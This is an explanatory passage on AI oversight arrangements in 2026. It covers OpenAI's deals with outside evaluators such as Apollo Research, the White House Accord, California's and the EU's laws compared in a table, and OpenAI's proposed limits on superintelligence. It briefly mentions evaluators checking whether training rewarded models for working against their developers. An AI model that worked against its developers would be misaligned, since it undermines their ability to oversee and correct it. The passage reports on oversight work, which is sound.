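thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four independent assessors, who will examine its claims. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to check, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. The post argues that this falls short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

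OpenAI presented these assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary.

Developers also have legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with two laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's AI Act. The California law requires developers to disclose their safety practices but, unlike SB 1047, does not require an annual independent audit.

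| Arrangement | Who must show something | What they must show | To whom | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's guidelines | The team training a model | That it has the risks under control | Senior leaders at OpenAI | Any of those leaders can stop the run |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | That they have working internal controls | An external auditor and a committee of their own board | No legal penalty |
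| California's act | Large developers of frontier AI | That they have a published safety plan and follow it | The public and state officials | Fines |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | That they have assessed and reduced serious risks | The European Commission | Fines, and possibly an order to withdraw the model |

None of these arrangements requires a developer to get an outside body's permission before it trains a more powerful model. In that respect, both laws give officials more work than Britain's rules for oil platforms do. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to reverse this default for one company by halting the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards.

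OpenAI has asked for stricter rules for everyone. Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond agreed levels of ability, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI said common standards would let companies be cautious without falling behind rivals.

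This would put the burden in decision on developers, as REACH does on chemical companies, and require more than data from them. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and outsiders cannot verify the figures it has published for its own models.
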